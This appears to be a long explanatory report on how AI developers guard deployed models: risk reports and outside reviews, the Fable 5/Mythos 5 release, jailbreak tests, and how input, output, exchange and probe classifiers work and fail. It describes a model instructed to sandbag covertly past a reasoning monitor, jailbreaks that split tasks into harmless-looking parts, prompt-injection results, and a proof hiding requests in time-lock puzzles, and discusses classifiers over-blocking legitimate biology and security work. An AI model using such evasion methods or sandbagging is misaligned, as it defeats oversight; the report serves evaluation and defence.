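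Multiplying the factors can mislead if they share a cause. Mowshowitz objects that if pervasive misalignment existed and nobody had noticed it, people would probably have failed to prevent its effects too. Then u would be close to 1 when it mattered most. Anthropic accepts a version of this problem, acknowledging that several of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities.

Anthropic raised its rating for this threat from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It says its arguments probably still support "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made it less certain. Mowshowitz finds several of the arguments unconvincing and leans towards "medium", but agrees that near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

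Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

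On this view, safety depends mainly on the models' limited ability, and the controls add a rather uncertain margin. But ability is the part of the argument most likely to change. If the next models can do more and the evidence about alignment stays the same, the argument will have to rely more on the controls, and METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had shown that the controls were strong enough for that.

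A judgement based on limited capability also depends on accurate capability tests, and a model could in principle underperform on them deliberately. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this covertly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. This isn't evidence that Claude models underperformed on purpose in Anthropic's tests, because Astra is another company's model and was following instructions. But it suggests that low scores will become less reassuring as models improve.

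### How far can outsiders check these claims?

Developers write risk reports and system cards about their own products and also decide what counts as dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a risk report. When the August report came out, the trust had not requested a review of it.

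Definitions can also change between reports, so a reader who sees only that a model is below a threshold might miss that the threshold has moved. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

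Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but the developer sets the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of the company's misalignment argument, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, though, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

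METR had much better access for its later work on automated research, but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers must also largely take on trust the conclusions of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

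OpenAI's public account of its safeguards likewise summarizes a longer internal report, which the company's leadership used to approve the release. The full report includes details that could help attackers, so it is sensible to withhold them, but this makes the controls most important to the release the hardest for outsiders to check.

Anthropic also had its own model Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review found the section largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, but Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Such admissions, like the disclosure about the missing filters, deserve more trust than the favourable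 test results because the company had little to gain from inventing them.

The test results are hard to compare. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside material. When the security company Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Repetition therefore explains part of the difference, and the choice of attacks probably explains much of the rest.

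Safety training can make a model seem less knowledgeable than it is on tests of dangerous capabilities, because refusals count as wrong answers. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The adjusted figure is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong.

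Outside testers often lack the time to resolve such questions. The UK AI Security Institute had only limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how the model's abilities might help it evade monitoring during longer tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Because the report covers internal agents, a hospital can't use it to judge which hosted model has the better safeguards for customers.

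## What did releasing one model under two sets of safeguards show?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

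Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is more informative about deployment controls than comparing two different models, because they are the same model under different safeguards. If their results on the same test differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be something Anthropic put around the model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in training and ability as well as in their safeguards, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in their results.

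Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects one of these, Anthropic's own apps switch to another model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user.

The comparison can't show how much the trained refusals contribute, because both versions have the same ones. Fable's scores would also change with a weaker or stronger fallback model. And because Anthropic vets the users of Mythos 5, their behaviour is a poor guide to what the public would do with the same access.

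### Tests with the safeguards on and off

With safeguards off, the model is a very capable attacker. In one test, Anthropic gave it known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. Mythos 5 turned them into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

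ExploitBench, a similar test, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. With safeguards on, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and didn't report separate scores for it. That level of capability would cut the success rate on the Firefox test to about a tenth.

That estimate may be slightly too favourable. The classifiers flagged the ExploitBench runs after 27 turns on average, so Fable had already done some work. A fallback model that takes over mid-conversation could build on that work, and its own test scores would not reflect that help.

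Anthropic also ran offensive tasks with Fable set to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and the model made no progress. The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody tried to evade the safeguards in this test. The result shows that the classifiers recognise an undisguised attack, which is a necessary but fairly undemanding requirement.

A harder test used an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training. It could take up to 400 turns, go back after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. These are different models, so this comparison isolates the effect of safeguards less well than one between Fable and Mythos. But Anthropic had chosen tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a lack of ability can't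 explain the low completion rate against Fable.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Details in the system card make this sound less impressive. The 1,000-hour estimate comes from a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts, or about one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick tries. Two succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a determined attacker could try.

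Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks. Fable sometimes carried out several malicious steps in these tasks, but the testers could not reliably get it to finish a task. The institute described these results as interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable with other models.

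Another outside partner had tested single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. The institute quickly succeeded with the same sort of request, which suggests that tests of public techniques are a weak guide to what skilled attackers can do with their own. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did so for complete attacks but not for single questions, and complete attacks matter more for the large-scale misuse that most worries Anthropic.

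### Why did the US government restrict both models?

On 12 June, three days after the release, the government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both versions. It did so after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

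On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a retrained classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic made this repair in about two weeks, without changing the model's weights. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique and gives little idea of how well the classifier will do against the next one.

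Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, though it thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

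Anthropic's later tests support its view of the bypass. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter cited national security but gave no details. The best argument for caution is probably that a limited jailbreak can be a first step. The UK AI Security Institute had turned answers to single questions into steps of an attack within days. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what Fable did in the report, but that doesn't show what the same technique might have produced on harder code. A short pause to find out would have been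 reasonable. It is less clear why the directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and didn't need a jailbreak.

### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to get past a safeguard. Some cyber requests, such as debugging, are clearly harmless, and others, such as building ransomware, are clearly harmful, but many fall in between. A classifier that blocked only requests that looked harmful would miss harmful ones that looked slightly milder than they were. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

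Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and all high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, where a security professional attacks a system with the owner's permission. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging and log analysis, but sometimes block them by mistake.

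A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only the safety margin. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category. But an outsider who gets a blocked request through can't easily tell whether the result is serious. A larger margin reduces the danger from a typical jailbreak, but it also gives people more harmless blocks to defeat and report, so it may increase the number of alarming reports.

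Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what the Amazon researchers needed a jailbreak to do in June is now permitted. This fits Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but it isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic wrote both the old rule and the new one.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale with four axes and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

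| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist work | The technique is already public |

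The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same result today would get level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass in that report would probably also get level 0.

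Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for measuring what it adds. But the baseline rises whenever a company releases a more capable model with weaker safeguards, so a jailbreak could move down the scale even though an attacker could do as much damage with it as before. A government worried about the total risk from AI-assisted attacks might reasonably want to know both what a jailbreak adds and how much damage an attacker could do with it.

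### What legitimate users lost

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and Anthropic considers Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's. The session figure is an average over all users, so a biologist could have seen a fallback in almost every session, while someone who drafts contracts may never have seen one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, acknowledged that Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says laboratory results and questions about symptoms are among the things that should now work better. In June, the hospital's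 letter about new symptoms might well have triggered the classifier.

The update did much less for researchers. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic accepts that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier fires. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but didn't publish a figure for how many the classifier misses.

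The classifier that allowed Fable to return in July also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. According to the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking group then traced the problem to the classifier, which was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own benchmarks gave a measure of this loss in September. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, with an emphasis on science and advanced engineering. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, which again share their weights, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. According to a footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, the gap comes from tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. Safeguards against hacking therefore seem to have lowered Fable's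 score by about a twelfth on tasks mostly unrelated to hacking.

Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gap is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real loss in performance, but the true loss could be much smaller or larger. The previous pair showed a gap in the same direction, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

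Whether this is a large loss depends on the alternative. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the fair comparison is with Opus. A user who dislikes being sent to Opus in 5% of cases would otherwise be using Opus every time. The benchmark supports this argument, since Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, then the latest Opus model, which scored 52.3%. The argument is weaker for people whose work sets off the classifiers all day.

 

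Security professionals are the obvious example. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. In September, paddo reported that a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who claimed to be in Anthropic's verification programme for security work, still found Fable unusable for detection engineering (writing rules for spotting attackers on a network). As paddo admits, this is an anecdote.

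### Can a fallback make the system less safe?

Using a fallback model can also make a system less safe in some ways. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, the system behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on several measures. The fallback models are less well aligned, and they answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. They are also less able to help with anything dangerous, so those answers probably matter little for deliberate misuse.

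Rerouting requests to a fallback model could matter more when an outsider plants instructions in a document or web page. In one of Anthropic's tests of such attacks on coding tasks, according to paddo, 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks were on the fallback model's replies, and none were on Fable's 2,826 replies. The classifiers determined which requests Fable answered, and those may have been the easier ones, so the result doesn't show that Fable would have resisted the other attacks. A fairer test would give both models the same requests with the classifiers off.

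### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Later releases suggest that the safeguards had blocked some legitimate requests unnecessarily. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The drop in false positives came partly from better classifiers and partly from the decision to allow vulnerability searches in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding work than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

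The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one with the help of a second, weaker model. They split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and never showed Fable the overall aim. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results unaided. A wider safety margin would stop this approach only by blocking a great deal of ordinary programming.

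Anthropic kept the same arrangement when it released the next pair on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and more organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between them. Wider access to Mythos should help the professionals whom Fable's classifiers hindered most. It also means that, for a growing group of users, protection against misuse depends less on the classifiers and more on how well Anthropic vets them.

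## How do input and output classifiers work, and how well do they hold?

Fable and Mythos differ in their classifiers. Anthropic has published two detailed papers on how it builds classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wrote the second, from January 2026, largely because the first design was expensive and attackers had found ways around it.

### From written rules to a stopped reply

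Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a document that lists in plain language what people may and may not get from the model. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifiers block too many harmless questions on the same subject.

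A version of Claude without safety training then writes the training examples, which are requests in each category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translate and paraphrase these and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new ones. The researchers also include harmless conversations from contractors, not customers. If a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

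They use the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt and also learns to block attempts to set up a private code for the reply, since an output check might not be able to decode it.

As the reply streams, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate, after each token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the system stops the reply. A single high estimate is enough to stop it, however low the later ones would have been, so training gradually puts more weight on the highest estimate so far.

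A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. To set thresholds for an improved version of the classifiers, the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on a public collection of multi-turn chats.

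### The 2025 results

The best-known figures from this study come from different versions of the system. The human attacks were on an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about such weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

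None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best participant answered six questions across all reports combined. Many of the higher-scoring answers came from rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or from getting a very long reply that incidentally earned marks, so the grading probably overstated how much useful help the attackers got.

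However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes the result much less impressive, because a filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past. One report at first seemed to describe a fully successful attack, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply. It is therefore useful to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

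The improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused about 19 more conversations (0.38%) in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The tests included types of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training data, but nobody attacked this version by hand.

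The rate of extra refusals also depends on how much the rules cover. Applying the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution produced a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also compared layers of defense using a sample of the human testers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the normal model. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Trained refusals made little difference, probably because the testers had already reworded their questions to avoid sounding harmful. But the models are old, and refusal training has improved a lot since.

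### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic acknowledges that a bug bounty on the first-generation 2025 design produced one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests in which participants found four jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average. Each got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

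These attacks were possible because each classifier received only part of the conversation. A prompt could look harmless until the model began to answer it, and a reply could look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt as the model writes the reply. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

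The table compares the systems they built. A high-risk break is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Cost relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 1.5 |
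| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 0.28 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 0.035 |

The newer system clearly uses less compute, but whether it is more robust is less certain. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

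Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The table lists the old design at 0.073%, a fairer baseline that makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this finding only in a footnote, but it is probably the best guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

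### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most of the compute savings come from running the compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a lightweight check has flagged as suspicious. The lightweight check examines all traffic but doesn't refuse anything itself, so a fairly high rate of false positives is acceptable.

Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as the main model and the second uses 50%. Running the second check on all traffic would add 50% to the compute used. If the first check forwards only 5% of traffic to the second, the two together add 1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%. If it forwards 20%, they add 11%, so the compute saved depends on how selective the first check is.

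The second check, which takes more compute, runs only on exchanges that the first check flags, so it can't catch what the first one misses. If the first check flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94% overall. The researchers therefore set the first check's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

In Anthropic's final system, the first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, since the second classifier would still need the same amount.

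### Probes that read hidden states

The first check in the final system is a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the model computes for each token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

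Training a probe to work during a reply is difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's score for that token before conversion to a probability. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop a reply.

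On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The final system therefore also gives the probe 55% of the weight in the second decision. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

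Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a long document, one harmful passage hardly changes the result. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped. In their two-step system, the probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and a full language model decides only the uncertain ones. This system made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

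Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final output. That is plausible, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results, for a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam. The team labelled more than a million separate passages within long sessions so that the probe could learn where the harm occurs. The probe also keeps a running memory of earlier text. In the main test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions.

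The probe had an advantage in this test because the test labels came from the same process as its training data. Kimi K3 had only a general description of the policy and one attempt at each passage. On single requests from an outside benchmark, the three text classifiers outperformed the probe when false positives had to be low. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one, although Kimi K3 classified whole sessions instead of monitoring them token by token.

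Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only attacks that the probe had not flagged by the end of the reply. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these results show less about how well it would hold against someone who had time to adapt to it.

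Small probes also add more overhead in practice than in theory. With 64 users at once, Beam produced 4.8% less text when the probe shared its chips, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss to 0.6% but required five chips instead of four.

### Classifiers that read the policy

In all these systems, the rules end up in a classifier's weights, so changing them means retraining. A policy-reading classifier instead takes the written rules as input, alongside the text it judges. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models of this type, which anyone can download. They reason about the policy before giving a label, and they show their reasoning.

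This would suit the hospital, which could write a rule that a summary may include the patient's symptoms but not a relative's diagnosis, then change the rule the next day without training anything. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines could install one of these classifiers beside it.

In OpenAI's internal test, a case counted as right only if the model applied several policies to it without a mistake. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right, compared with 43.2% for the much more capable GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for the model it was built from. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores. If each case involved ten policies and errors were independent, for example, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 93% on each policy.

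OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a model that reads a policy and reasons about it. The reasoning is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI runs smaller classifiers first on its own services and sometimes lets the reasoning finish after the user has received the reply.

A classifier that follows written instructions might also follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the system's instructions in two such classifiers. The larger model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, both worse than the models they were built from. The tests used ordinary chat, which OpenAI advises against using these classifiers for, so the results suggest a risk but don't measure it.

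### Why most flags may be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million exchanges, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flags, or 0.94%, would be correct.

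For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Catching every attack would add only five correct flags. The real rate of harmful exchanges is uncertain and surely differs between subjects. If it were 1 in 1,000, nearly half of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

How a provider responds to a flag should depend on how often flags are wrong. Even if 99 flags in 100 are wrong, it is reasonable to send a flagged exchange to a second classifier, but banning an account over one flag would be very unfair. A first check that uses little compute also makes the second check easier by filtering out most harmless traffic. If the first check passes on 5% of all exchanges, including 99% of the harmful ones, then about 1 in 5,000 of the exchanges that reach the second check is harmful, instead of 1 in 100,000.

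Long sessions make false alarms more likely. If each exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 200 exchanges has an 18% chance of at least one. A single false alarm can interrupt hours of legitimate work, so Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged.

### What have theorists proved about filters?

Better classifiers may not be enough if some attacks are undetectable in principle. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no efficient prompt filter exists.

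The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are sealed messages that are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with more computers. A harmful request is sealed in such a puzzle, which is then hidden in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but a faster filter does not. The filter also can't refuse just the prompts that contain puzzles, because it can't tell them from innocent ones.

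The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept, and that the filter is much faster than the model and can't use the model's internal states. It also needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

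A similar result holds for output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. The proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm, so that a reply counts as harmful because of a hidden message that the filter can't open in time.

Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". This claim is broader than their theorems, which show only that filters fail for some models, and those may not include Claude or GPT-6. A company that trains its own model has no reason to build one that obeys instructions hidden in puzzles, so the result is more relevant to someone who filters a model from a supplier they don't trust. The proof doesn't rule out probes, because they read the model's internal states, but it doesn't show that they work either.

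Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give three earlier arguments. One uses Rice's theorem to show that no method can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. This applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and they accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. A filter could also refuse programs that it can't analyse, though it would then block some harmless ones.

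If a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user chooses, any text could be a harmful answer in disguise, so a filter that examines only the reply must allow everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues note that this strict result doesn't cover systems that also examine the prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier examines both the prompt and the reply, and Cunningham and colleagues introduced it partly to stop attacks of this kind.

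Their third argument, which seems the most serious in practice, is that attackers can split a harmful task into harmless parts, much as the testers of Fable 5.1 did. Each part is harmless on its own, so neither a better classifier nor access to hidden states would solve the problem. The attacker still has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. This need for knowledge protects most against novices, who are developers' main worry with biological weapons, and least against skilled hackers.

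Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and using access controls and user monitoring, as people do with other systems that nobody can make perfectly secure. They don't conclude that safeguards are useless.

### Raising the cost and buying time

Developers can accept all these theorems and still defend their classifiers, because a classifier can be useful without stopping every attack. It can slow attacks down, increase the resources they require and reduce what attackers gain, which gives the provider more time to notice them.

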